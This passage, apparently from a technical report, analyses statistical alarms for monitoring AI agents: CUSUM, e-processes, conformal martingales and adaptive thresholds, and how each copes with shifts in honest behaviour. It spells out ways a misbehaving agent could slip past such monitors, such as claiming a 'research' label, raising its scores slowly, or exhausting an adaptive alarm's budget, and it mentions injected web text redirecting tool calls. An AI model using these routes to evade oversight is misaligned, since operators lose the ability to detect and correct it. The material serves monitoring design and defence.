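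Rahman and colleagues derived the bound for a related problem, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or email to change the arguments of an agent's tool calls. They set a separate threshold for each role an argument can play, such as a recipient, a credential or the body of a message, to limit the share of altered arguments that get through. The smallest limit they can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples for that role, so a 1% limit needs 99 examples. Recipients and other targets had between 145 and 531 examples, enough for a 1% limit. Credentials had between 0 and 22, and their smallest limit averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

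They therefore pooled the rarest roles into one group of high-risk arguments. This is a sensible fallback, but the α/s bound also applies within the pool, so the guarantee is weaker for credentials than for recipients, even though a stolen credential may do more harm.

Partial pooling estimates a context's baseline by combining its own average with the average over all contexts, which wastes less information when contexts have few runs. Suppose honest means differ between contexts by a standard deviation of 0.25, and a new context has only ten independent steps. The average of those ten steps is typically off by 0.32, and the average over all contexts is off by 0.25. Partial pooling, with 38% of the weight on the new context's own average, is off by about 0.20. Splitting a context improves the baseline only if the parts differ by more than the extra estimation error. An operator with 300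 runs and 100 possible labels will usually do better with five broad contexts than with one context per label.

### Reusing old runs when the mix changes

When only the mix of work changes, the operator can reweight old runs instead of collecting new ones. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration runs were routine and 10 were research, and the work is now evenly split. Each routine run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each research run gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. These weights make the old runs match the new mix, so the operator can choose the threshold from the weighted distribution of each run's maximum cumulative evidence.

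The price is a smaller effective sample size, given by

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which is 36 here. The 100 runs now carry about as much information as 36 runs drawn from the new mix, because ten research runs represent half the work. That is too few for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, which the original 100 supported.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the idea without fixed context labels. It describes each run by features such as its request, retrieved documents and tool calls, and gives the most weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. The system accepts a run if its risk score is low enough and otherwise intervenes by searching again, declining to answer or calling a person. The threshold is meant to keep the share of runs that are both accepted and faulty below 8%.

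Their most realistic test used an automated loop that retrieved passages, called a counting tool and answered questions. In the second half, they made retrieval less reliable and added more tasks that needed the tool. With a fixed threshold on whole-run scores, 22.9% of the later runs were accepted failures. ToolChain-CRC reduced this to 5.5%, but it intervened on 86.4% of tasks. Retrieval failed on 91.4% of those tasks, so many of the interventions were probably justified. Opoku and Banahene don't report the sound runs separately, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The test didn't use a language model. In most of their other experiments, the fixed threshold already met the target.

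The 5.5% is an experimental result, and the theory does not guarantee it. Opoku and Banahene's theorem requires the measured risk to be below the target by a margin of √(log(m/δ)/(2n_eff)), where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n_eff is the effective sample size, about 321 in this test. With ten candidates and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 9.1 percentage points, which is more than the whole 8% target. The theorem also adds a term for the distance between old and new runs. In a separate audit after a simulated change, the margin and this term together had a median of 67.5 percentage points. Opoku and Banahene describe this figure as a warning that the calibration runs no longer support strong claims, which is the best use for it.

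Reweighting corrects for changes in how often each kind of run occurs. It can't correct for changes in how the agent behaves on the same kind of run, or for new kinds of run, because there are no earlier examples to reweight.

### A tool with no history

If an operator connects an agent to a new payments tool, there are no healthy runs with that tool from which to estimate a context mean or set a threshold. Abbasi and colleagues' experiment showed how badly an arbitrary default can perform.

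The operator can work out the drawback of each available default. If the alarm uses the routine baseline of 0 but honest work with the new tool averages 0.5, it will give a false alarm about every 38 steps. If it uses the research baseline of 0.5 but the true average is 0, misbehaviour that adds one standard deviation will take 38 steps to detect instead of 10. Skipping the new tool's steps avoids both errors, but then nothing the agent does with the tool can raise the total.

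Thresholds set on old tasks sometimes work on new ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) set alarm thresholds for robots on tasks from their training and applied them to new tasks, where the false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately. Successful runs had similar scores on both, which suggested that the thresholds still worked. But Dubey's monitor gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs after the model changed. An operator can't know in advance whether old thresholds will work for a new tool. It is safer to have people review the first 59 runs that use the payments tool, then set a threshold from those runs and let the automatic alarm take over. For a tool that agents use twice a week, this would take more than six months, so it may be simpler to always require human approval before they use it.

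### A label the agent can change

Steiner and colleagues thought there was good reason to leave lung disease and the difficulty of the arteries out of the Parsonnet score, because a surgeon could exaggerate either one, knowingly or not, and influence his or her own chart until he or she "always appears to perform better than predicted".

An agent may have the same opportunity. Suppose the monitor decides whether a run is routine or research from the agent's own plan, or from the tools it chooses to call. A misbehaving agent on a routine ticket could describe its work as open-ended research and gain a baseline of 0.5:

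| Rise in the score from misbehaviour | Steps to detect with the routine label | Steps to detect with the research label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 938 |
| 1 | 10 | 38 |

With the false label, misbehaviour that raises the score by 0.5 sets off the alarm no sooner than honest work would. The agent can get the false label without intending to. If text planted in a web page diverts it from a routine ticket into a long search through private files, the search can make the run look like research. ToolChain-CRC has the same weakness. Its weights depend partly on the agent's tool calls, so a run full of strange calls gets compared with the strangest calibration runs.

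The operator can limit the context to facts the agent doesn't control: the user's original request, the tools the operator has granted, the model version and the harness. This loses some accuracy, since what an agent has done so far is often the best guide to what it will do next. A request that looked routine may also turn into legitimate research halfway through. In that case the operator could have a person or a separate system approve the change of label, and run a second alarm on how often agents request these changes.

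## Alarms that allow for a range of normal behaviour

Predicting honest scores from context requires calibration runs for every context, and it fails when behaviour changes in a way the context doesn't show. In a less demanding approach, the operator specifies a set of honest-score distributions that count as normal, rather than a single one. For example, the set could include every distribution in which the monitor flags at most 5% of steps. The alarm's false-alarm guarantee must then hold for the whole set, even if behaviour shifts from one distribution to another during a run.

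### A bet against a 5% flag rate

Suppose the monitor either flags or doesn't flag each step. The operator claims that, whatever has happened so far in a run, an honest agent's next step has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. To test this claim, the alarm keeps a running measure of the evidence against it, starting at 1. Each flagged step multiplies the measure by 2, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.947.

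Each multiplier is the probability of the outcome at a 10% flag rate divided by its probability at a 5% flag rate, which gives 0.10/0.05 = 2 for a flag and 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 for no flag. Statisticians describe the procedure as a series of bets by a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it at every step, at odds that make money in the long run if flags come 10% of the time.

If the next step's true chance of a flag is p, the average multiplier is

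2p + 0.947(1 − p) = 1 + 1.053(p − 0.05)

This is exactly 1 when p is 5%, and less than 1 when p is lower, so the gambler can't expect to gain at any step while the operator's claim is true. The chance of a flag can be 1% at one step and 4% at the next, and the steps don't have to be independent, so the chance can depend on everything the agent has done before.

The evidence is therefore an e-process, because its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that counts as normal, whenever the operator stops watching. If the alarm fires when the evidence first reaches a threshold c, a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance of a false alarm to at most 1/c. To prove this, suppose the operator stops watching when the alarm fires or at step n, whichever comes first. The expected evidence at that point is at most 1. The evidence is never negative, and it is at least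 c if the alarm has fired, so c times the chance of an alarm by step n is at most 1. Dividing by c gives the bound, which holds for every n and therefore for a run of any length.

With a threshold of 1,000, at most one honest run in 1,000 will ever raise an alarm, however long the runs last.

The evidence is a product, so the operator finds the detection time by averaging the logarithm of the multiplier. If misbehaviour raises the flag rate to 10%, the average is 0.1 × log 2 + 0.9 × log 0.947, or about 0.0207 per step. Dividing the logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.91, by this average shows that the evidence takes about 335 steps to reach a threshold of 1,000. It reaches a threshold of 20, which limits false alarms to 5% of runs, in about 145 steps. At a flag rate of 20%, the evidence reaches 1,000 in about 72 steps.

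This bet gains evidence in the long run only when the flag rate is above 7.2%. An operator who also wants to detect a rate of 7% can bet on 7%, with multipliers of 1.4 and 0.979, but reaching 1,000 then takes about 1,800 steps. The operator can also split the starting money equally between the two bets and add the results. The sum is still an e-process, and it detects a rate of 10% at most about 34 steps later than the first bet alone.

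Aggressive bets can fail completely. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) consider an agent on a line of cells whose intended moves should succeed between 65% and 85% of the time, but wind raises the success rate of moves to the right to 95%. A bet that multiplies the evidence by 1/0.85 after each success and by 0 after each failure has an average multiplier of 1.12 in the wind, but the first failure permanently reduces the evidence to zero. A milder bet, with multipliers of 1.1 and 0.4, has a lower average multiplier, but its evidence reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right.

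### Restarting the evidence

With the simple bet, a period of good behaviour delays the alarm if the agent later misbehaves, a weakness that CUSUM's floor at zero was meant to fix. If an honest agent has a flag rate of 2%, its evidence falls to about 0.0004 after 200 steps. If misbehaviour then raises the flag rate to 10%, the evidence takes about 380 steps to climb back to 1 and another 335 to reach 1,000.

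Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every step. A change at step 200 then has a fresh bet waiting for it, with no losses to recover. The total of all these bets is easy to update. If L is the multiplier at the current step, the new total is

M_new = L × (M_old + 1)

The 1 is the money for the new bet. A second version, L × max(M_old, 1), keeps only the most successful bet, and its logarithm is an ordinary CUSUM. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the same idea as starting a new test in every round and declaring a change as soon as any active test rejects.

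Restarting weakens the promise. After τ steps, the gambler has put in τ units of money at odds that are fair at best, so the expected total is at most the expected number of steps:

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

Shin and colleagues call any process with this property an e-detector. The total is at least c when the alarm fires, so the average run length is also at least c. With a threshold of 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 steps on average under every distribution that counts as normal. Rates of 10% now take about 300 steps to detect, however long the agent was honest first. But a long enough honest stream can still end in a false alarm, so an operator who shuts agents down automatically may prefer the slower alarm with Ville's bound.

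Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. The team's first season was poor, so the researchers defined "normal" as an average points difference of −1 or worse, and looked for a rise to above +1. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, and didn't model the distribution of scores. They set the threshold to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and the method detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

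*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, a 2022 review of this field, says that e-detectors are, as far as its authors know, the first methods with a proven average run length for many problems where no family of distributions is specified.

However, the actual average run length can be much longer than the guaranteed minimum. In the running example, CUSUM's total is the logarithm of an e-detector, so a threshold of 5 guarantees an average run length of at least e^5, or 148 steps. The actual figure is 938 if the scores follow the assumed bell curve. Guaranteeing 938 steps requires a threshold of 6.84, and misbehaviour that adds one standard deviation then takes about 14 steps to detect instead of 10. The gap is much larger for the flags, where a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps between false alarms but gives roughly 75,000 if the honest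 flag rate is a steady 5%.

### Designing for the worst permitted case

An operator can get a tighter threshold by working out which permitted behaviour is hardest to tell from misbehaviour. If honest flag rates are at most 5% and the operator wants to detect rates of 10% or more, the hardest case is an honest rate of 5% and a misbehaving rate of 10%. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, call this a least favourable pair. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other rule with the same false-alarm guarantee has a shorter worst-case delay across all these honest and misbehaving rates than the CUSUM designed for this pair.

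The operator can then set the threshold by calculating run lengths at a steady flag rate of 5%. This threshold still works if the rate varies, as long as it never exceeds 5%. Adding random flags to an honest run until every step had exactly a 5% chance of one could only make the alarm fire earlier, so the real run must take at least as long to raise a false alarm. For an average run length of 1,000 steps, the evidence threshold can be roughly 16 instead of 1,000, and the alarm detects a flag rate of 10% in about 100 steps instead of 300.

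The same approach works for numerical scores. Suppose the mean score under honest behaviour can be anything up to 0.25, misbehaviour raises it to at least 1, and the standard deviation is always 1. The least favourable pair of means is then 0.25 and 1, and the right slack is their midpoint, 0.625. With a threshold of about 6.3, the average run length is 938 steps when the honest mean is 0.25 and about 14,500 when it is 0. The alarm takes about 16 steps to detect a rise in the mean from 0 to 1. The earlier compromise between routine tickets and research, with a slack of 0.75 and a threshold of 8.5, was the robust CUSUM for honest means up to 0.5.

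The theorem has three conditions:

- The same honest distribution must be the worst one at every level of evidence. For any level, the log-likelihood ratio must exceed it at least as often under the least favourable honest distribution as under any other honest one. Likewise, it must exceed that level least often under the least favourable misbehaving distribution.
- No honest distribution may produce scores that are impossible under the least favourable one.
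- The log-likelihood ratio must be a continuous function of the score.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues list several sets that meet the first condition. One is a contamination set, in which most steps follow a known distribution and a small share may follow any distribution. This suits an operator who understands most of an agent's work but expects occasional unusual steps.

The first condition is harder to meet when the spread of honest scores can also change. A wider bell curve produces more very high scores than a narrower one but also more very low ones, so neither curve is worst at every level. Liang and Veeravalli (2021), in *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection*, use a weaker condition, which on the honest side only requires the average multiplier to be at most 1 under every permitted distribution. This is the same as requiring a fair bet. They prove that if the steps are independent,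 a CUSUM with a threshold of b on the log scale averages at least e^b steps before a false alarm, even if every honest step has a different permitted distribution.

For example, suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with a mean of up to 0.25 and a variance of up to 2. A slack of 0.625 and a threshold of about 18 guarantee at least 938 steps before a false alarm. Detecting a rise in the mean to 1 takes about 48 steps, compared with 16 when the variance was known to be 1.

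Allowing for a wide range also slows detection when normal behaviour produces fewer flags than the limit allows. If the honest flag rate is 1% and the operator knows it, a flag can multiply the evidence by 10 and an unflagged step by 0.909. At a flag rate of 10%, the evidence then reaches 1,000 in about 48 steps, instead of 335 with a limit of 5%.

### What varies in "nonstationary" results

Many papers on nonstationary change detection don't address changing honest behaviour. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, 2023), the data follow one fixed distribution before the change, and only the distribution afterwards varies. In the paper's examples, an approaching aircraft gives an increasingly strong signal and daily infections rise and fall during a pandemic, but the background before either event is assumed to be steady. For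 an agent, the same assumption would mean that honest work always looks the same, though misbehaviour can take many forms.

Other results allow the honest distribution to be unknown, but not to change. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (Moushegian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a heart monitor. Patients have different resting heart rates, so a monitor that assumes the usual rate may give false alarms for a healthy patient with an unusual one. The paper's method allows for a set of possible rates, but assumes that each patient's distribution stays the same until the change the monitor is meant to detect. This would suit an agent whose behaviour settles down after it receives a new model, but not one that alternates between routine tickets and research.

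*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), one of the newest papers on e-detectors, also assumes that observations are independent and have the same distribution until a change occurs. Even Liang and Veeravalli return to a fixed honest distribution for their main problem, arguing that many systems have reached a steady state before the change.

An operator should therefore check what a theorem assumes about the pre-change data. Liang and Veeravalli's bound allows those data to vary within the permitted set. Shin and colleagues also allow steps to depend on one another, because each of their permitted distributions describes a whole sequence.

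### Limits that depend on what has happened

A single limit of 5% may be too low for research and unnecessarily high for routine work. Kurečka and colleagues let the permitted set depend on the history, so an operator could allow a flag rate of 5% on a routine ticket and 25% on research. The multipliers on research might then be 2 for a flagged step and 0.667 for an unflagged one, which is a fair bet at a 25% flag rate. The evidence carries over when the agent switches tasks, and Ville's bound still holds because every bet is fair. The operator needs only an upper limit for each context, not a full distribution.

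The limit can also depend on the previous step. In one case that Mousavi and Reynolds calculated, only 1% of items were flagged overall, but an item that followed a flagged one had a 21% chance of being flagged. A 5% limit at every step would not hold for that process, so the operator would need a higher limit after each flag.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any alarm with a guaranteed false-alarm probability can be replaced by a betting alarm that has the same guarantee and fires no later than the original on any permitted history. The result requires that there are finitely many possible observations and that the set of permitted probabilities has a suitable shape, such as a range for each outcome.

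The speed of detection then depends on how well the bets fit the change. In their example, the agent moves along a line of 13 cells, choosing to go left 90% of the time, and an unmodelled wind pushes it to the right. They compared four ways of betting, each with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm:

| What the bet uses | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true effect of the wind, known in advance | 130 |
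| The agent's position and the model's predictions, with the best bet learned during the run | 350 |
| Only how probable each outcome was under the model, with the best bet learned during the run | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for each move in each cell | 2,100 |

The last method was slow because it had to learn about the wind separately in every cell. A monitor that treated every combination of tool, arguments and previous steps as a separate case would have the same problem, since a language-model agent rarely repeats an exact situation.

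The main experiments covered 925 cases, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps in each. In the 148 cases where the real system was within the permitted range, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit. In the other cases, the new method missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true system raised an alarm, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier approaches. All the test systems were small simulated worlds or standard probabilistic models with known rules, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how easily an operator could find suitable limits for a language-model agent.

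### Comparing new scores with old ones

Conformal test martingales don't need a stated limit, because they compare new scores with old ones. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The method gives each new score a p-value, which is the fraction of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random).

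The alarm can then multiply its evidence by 1.5 − p for each new p-value p, which amounts to betting on low p-values. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the evidence by 1.48, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Under exchangeability the average p-value is 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1 and Ville's bound applies. This works for any score distribution, and the operator doesn't have to know which one.

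But a harmless change of task breaks exchangeability. If vaguer requests raise the honest mean in the running example from 0 to 0.25, the average p-value falls from 0.5 to 0.43. With a large set of calibration scores, this bet would reach a threshold of 100 in about 170 steps. The alarm would reflect a real change in the scores, but not misbehaviour.

Steps within a run aren't exchangeable either, since an agent usually reads files before it edits them. Kurečka and colleagues reject conformal martingales for their problem because of this dependence. An operator could give each complete run a single score instead, but a change in the mix of tasks would still raise an alarm.

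*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to tolerate some changes. Its example is a hospital system that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. If more young adults arrive, the system may be just as reliable because it has already processed many young adults' records, and an alarm would then be unnecessary. But if a new microbe makes children much sicker than the system predicts, the hospital needs an alarm quickly.

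WATCH runs two martingales. The first tracks only the inputs, such as patients' ages. When it detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. WATCH then recalculates the p-values in the second martingale, giving more weight to old cases that resemble the current ones. If the changed inputs fully explain the new scores, the weighted p-values are spread evenly and the evidence doesn't grow. If only the second martingale raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct.

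Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical spending. A model predicted each person's spending, with an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After 500 of the 3,000 test cases, they changed the mix of people in a way that didn't make the intervals less reliable. On average over 200 repetitions, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one adapted and did not.

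The experiments also covered image recognition with artificially brightened pictures. When the brightening was mild and more than half the pictures were unchanged, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one didn't. At the strongest brightening, with only 30% of pictures unchanged, both raised an alarm. This part had only five repetitions.

Adapting to harmless changes didn't noticeably slow the detection of harmful ones. In three other tests, Prinster and colleagues changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%. The last column shows an earlier method that tracks how often the prediction intervals miss:

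| Data | Weighted martingale: average delay | Ordinary martingale: average delay | Tracking misses: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 115 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 cases | 192 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 170 cases | 803 cases |

For an agent, the inputs could be the user's request and the available tools, and the outcome could be the monitor's score for the whole run. WATCH would tolerate a new mix of familiar tasks and raise an alarm if scores rose on the same tasks. But a harmless model update would also change scores on the same tasks, so WATCH would treat it as harmful. A new tool with no similar past runs could raise an alarm too. As with context labels, the inputs have to exclude anything the agent controls. Prinster and colleagues name AI agents as a subject for future work.

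WATCH's false-alarm bound also assumes that the estimated weights are exactly right, which no classifier trained on limited data can guarantee. The general theorem further requires that a new observation not depend on the order of earlier values, though it may depend on which values they were. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues say that their experiments are unaffected, because the changes they tested for meet the condition automatically. The steps in an agent's run generally wouldn't meet it.

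### Who sets the range, and what happens outside it

None of these theorems tells the operator what to count as normal. Each takes a description of honest behaviour as given and makes a promise that depends on it:

| Method | What the operator must be right about | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against a flag limit | The chance of a flag never exceeds the limit, given everything so far | A limited chance of ever raising a false alarm |
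| E-detector | The same | A minimum average run length |
| Robust CUSUM | The set of honest distributions, including the worst one | A minimum average run length, with the shortest worst-case delay |
| Conformal test martingale | The order of honest scores carries no information | A limited chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| WATCH | Only the mix of inputs changes, and the estimated weights are right | A limited chance of ever raising a false alarm |

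The promise can fail quickly when honest behaviour leaves the range. For the bet against 5%, with a threshold of 1,000 and independent flags at a steady rate, the chance of a false alarm in an unlimited run is:

| Honest flag rate | Chance of ever raising a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | At most 0.1% |
| 6% | Just under 3% |
| 7% | About 50% |
| 8% | Certain, typically after about 1,200 steps |
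| 20% | Certain, typically after about 72 steps |

An increase of one percentage point therefore makes false alarms more than 20 times as likely. If an agent moves to research tasks where the monitor flags 20% of honest steps, a limit set for routine tickets gives a false alarm within about 72 steps on average.

The operator can leave a margin between the usual flag rate and the limit. If a monitor flags 30 of 1,000 independent honest steps, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 4.1%, so a limit of 5% looks reasonable for that kind of work. But this calculation only covers the average rate. The bet needs the limit to hold after every possible history, including situations that calibration runs never reached, and no finite set of runs can confirm that. The operator can at least check the flag rate separately for each task, for each tool and for steps that follow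 a flag. Raising the limit makes false alarms less likely, but the alarm then can't detect misbehaviour that keeps the flag rate within the new limit.

Estimating the multipliers from data can also invalidate the guaranteed limit on false alarms, even if behaviour never changes. Sadhuka and colleagues' E-valuator learns a ratio from past runs. If that ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would limit the false-alarm rate to α, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains. But when Sadhuka and colleagues tried a threshold based on Ville's bound, with some added randomness, the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on only one of the three datasets they discuss. They think errors in the estimated ratio caused the failures. Thresholds set from complete calibration runs don't need the ratio to be exact. The bet against a flag limit avoids estimation errors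 because its multipliers follow directly from the limit.

A limit that can be trusted may prevent many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared alarms on a language model that repeatedly judged a fixed set of items. When nothing had changed, an e-process gave false alarms in 3% of streams, while a standard test applied to a moving window did so in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. But a fixed set of items is the easiest case, because the normal range doesn't depend on what users ask next.

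## Updating the baseline while the monitor runs

Separate baselines and permitted ranges both require the operator to describe normal behaviour before monitoring starts. The monitor could instead estimate it from recent scores. If users' requests become vaguer over a month and scores rise as a result, the baseline rises too and the false alarms stop. But the baseline can also rise when misbehaviour raises the scores, so it matters how fast the baseline may move and what evidence may move it.

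### A chart that learns from every step

The self-starting CUSUM, which Hawkins proposed in 1987, needs only three scores to begin. Lombard and Hawkins set out how it works. When score n arrives, the chart compares it with the n − 1 scores before it:

W_n = (X_n − mean of earlier scores) / (standard deviation of earlier scores)

If the scores are independent and normal, W_n multiplied by √((n − 1)/n) follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution because the mean and standard deviation are estimates. The chart converts each t value to the standard normal score with the same cumulative probability, then feeds that score into an ordinary CUSUM.

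Suppose nine scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1, and the tenth is 2.4. Then W is 2.0, but the chart adds only about 1.67 (before subtracting the slack), because nine scores are weak evidence that the tenth is unusual. After 1,000 steps, this reduction is negligible.

The chart keeps learning after misbehaviour starts. If an agent is honest for n₀ steps and its scores then rise by δ, the average deviation after j more steps is

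δ × n₀ / (n₀ + j)

If an agent is honest for ten steps and its scores then rise by one standard deviation, their deviation from the updated baseline falls from 1 to 0.5 within the next ten steps. The deviation then equals the slack, so the total stops climbing after an average gain of only about 2. For the average gain to reach the threshold of 5, the agent must be honest for about 25 steps before the rise, or more, because the estimated standard deviation also grows as it includes the higher scores.

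Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example with ten normal observations followed by twenty that are one standard deviation higher. The chart detects the change, but Bourazas warns that the signal may weaken as the estimates include more of the new data. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls the initial period of normal behaviour the chart's "learning time" and says a short one is highly desirable. The chart has no learning time if an agent misbehaves from its first step.

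This method suits a baseline that is unknown but constant, and works poorly when the baseline changes because it gives every past step equal weight. If honest scores rise by 0.25 after 1,000 steps, the running mean needs another 1,000 steps to absorb half the rise, and a false alarm will probably come first. After the alarm, the chart estimates the new level from a new warm-up sample, so each harmless change causes about one false alarm.

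Lombard and Hawkins also recommend CUSUMs built on ranks, which use only each new score's position among the earlier ones. These need no warm-up data and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the agent's scores still become part of the baseline, whether or not its behaviour is normal.

### A baseline that forgets

An exponentially weighted average gives recent steps more weight than old ones. After each score x_t, the baseline m moves a fraction L of the way towards it:

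m_t = m_(t−1) + L × (x_t − m_(t−1))

The CUSUM accumulates the residual x_t − m_(t−1), which is the current score minus the previous baseline, instead of the raw score. With an update rate of L = 0.02, a step's weight in the baseline halves after about 34 more steps.

If honest scores in the running example rise by 0.25 and stay there, a frozen baseline gives false alarms indefinitely, one every 142 steps on average. With the moving baseline, the residual falls from 0.25 to about 0.03 within 100 steps, so false alarms soon return to their old frequency.

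A sudden rise in scores caused by misbehaviour fades in the same way. If they jump by one standard deviation, the total takes about 13 steps to reach 5, compared with 10 with a frozen baseline. The residual drops below the slack after about 35 steps, so an alarm that hasn't fired by then probably won't. At update rates above about 0.03, the baseline catches up so quickly that the total doesn't reach 5 on average.

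Slow changes are harder still. Suppose scores rise by s at every step, and let g be the gap between the current score and the baseline, ignoring noise. In the next step the score moves s further away, while the baseline closes a fraction L of the gap:

new gap = (1 − L) × g + s

The gap stops growing when the two effects balance, which happens at g = s/L. The baseline then follows the scores at a constant distance, however far they climb. If s/L is less than the slack k, the average residual stays below the slack and the total has no tendency to rise. The condition for this is

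s < kL

With k = 0.5 and L = 0.02, the limit is 0.01 standard deviations per step. At that rate, scores could rise by ten standard deviations over 1,000 steps without pushing the total up on average.

The alarm can still fire by chance, and it does so more often as the residual approaches the slack. Siegmund's approximation gives:

| Rise over 1,000 steps, in standard deviations | Average residual | Mean steps to an alarm |
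|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 938 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 760 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 620 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 415 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 142 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 38 |

These times are calculated as if the residuals were independent. The actual times are longer because the baseline rises slightly during each chance run of high scores.

A rise of one standard deviation over 1,000 steps therefore hardly changes how often the alarm fires, and an operator who saw an alarm after 620 steps would have no reason to think it wasn't false. With a frozen baseline, misbehaviour of that size takes about 10 steps to detect once it is fully present. The calculation doesn't depend on the cause of the trend, so an alarm designed not to respond to slow harmless change is just as unlikely to respond to slow misbehaviour.

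### Steering the threshold to a target

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold instead of the baseline. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced it for forecasts that give a range, such as an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When a change in the data makes these intervals miss the true value too often, the method widens them until the miss rate returns to 10%.

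An operator can apply it to an alarm by treating each alarm as a miss. Let α be the target alarm frequency, and let the threshold at step t be the level that a fraction α_t of recent scores exceed. After each step, the rule is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the alarm fired and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. An alarm lowers α_t, which raises the threshold. A quiet step raises α_t slightly, which lowers the threshold.

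For a target of 1% and a step size of γ = 0.005, an alarm lowers α_t by 0.00495 and a quiet step raises it by 0.00005, so it takes 99 quiet steps to cancel one alarm. A larger γ makes the threshold adapt faster but also makes it less stable.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, over T steps, the alarm frequency differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof relies on α_t staying between −γ and 1 + γ. When α_t falls below 0, the rule sets the threshold to infinity, so no alarm can fire and α_t rises. When α_t exceeds 1, every step counts as an alarm and α_t falls. Because α_t is bounded, the departures from the target must nearly cancel out. The proof doesn't use any property of the scores, so the result holds however they change.

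Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, using 90% intervals. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed setting failed to contain the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive intervals stayed near the 90% target. They showed results for only four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method worked on all twelve.

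*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one, because it holds only on average over the stream. For a target of 1%, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 steps, the bound allows a difference of two percentage points, which is not very informative. The limit on too many alarms is much tighter, though. Since α_t can't fall below −γ, the number of alarms in T steps is at most

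αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ

If α₁ is also 1%, that is three more than the target. Over 10,000 steps the alarm can fire at most 103 times.

That limit suits a forecast, but it is a serious problem for an alarm because it still applies when the agent misbehaves. Suppose an agent starts misbehaving when α_t is 0.01 and sets off an alarm at each of the next three steps. Then α_t is −0.00485, the threshold is infinite, and the alarm can't fire for about 97 steps whatever the agent does. Afterwards the threshold adjusts until the alarm again fires about once in 100 steps. Over a long period, an operator who counts alarms sees them on about 1% of steps with an honest agent and at most about 1% with a misbehaving one.

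The operator can still learn something from a cluster of alarms or a sharp rise in the threshold. But to judge how much of a rise is suspicious, the operator needs a baseline for the threshold, and so faces the original problem again.

A better version counts only false alarms. A person reviews every alarm, and err_t is 1 only if they judge that the agent was honest. The limit of three above the target then applies to false alarms, and correctly identified misbehaviour no longer raises the threshold. At a 1% target, this requires about ten reviews per 1,000 honest steps. It also requires reviewers who can recognise misbehaviour, because each case they wrongly dismiss makes the alarm less sensitive.

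### The case against both kinds of baseline

A frozen baseline produces false alarms when honest behaviour changes, and a moving one misses slow misbehaviour. The argument that no baseline rule can avoid both problems has three premises:

- Honest scores sometimes change by enough to make a frozen alarm unreliable. The calculations for small shifts support this, although few studies have measured the size of the shifts in standard deviations.
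- The alarm uses only the scores. It must therefore treat two identical sequences of scores in the same way, even if one comes from an honest agent.
- Some misbehaviour raises the scores as slowly and by as much as some harmless change does.

If all three hold, any rule that stays quiet during the harmless change will also stay quiet during the misbehaviour.

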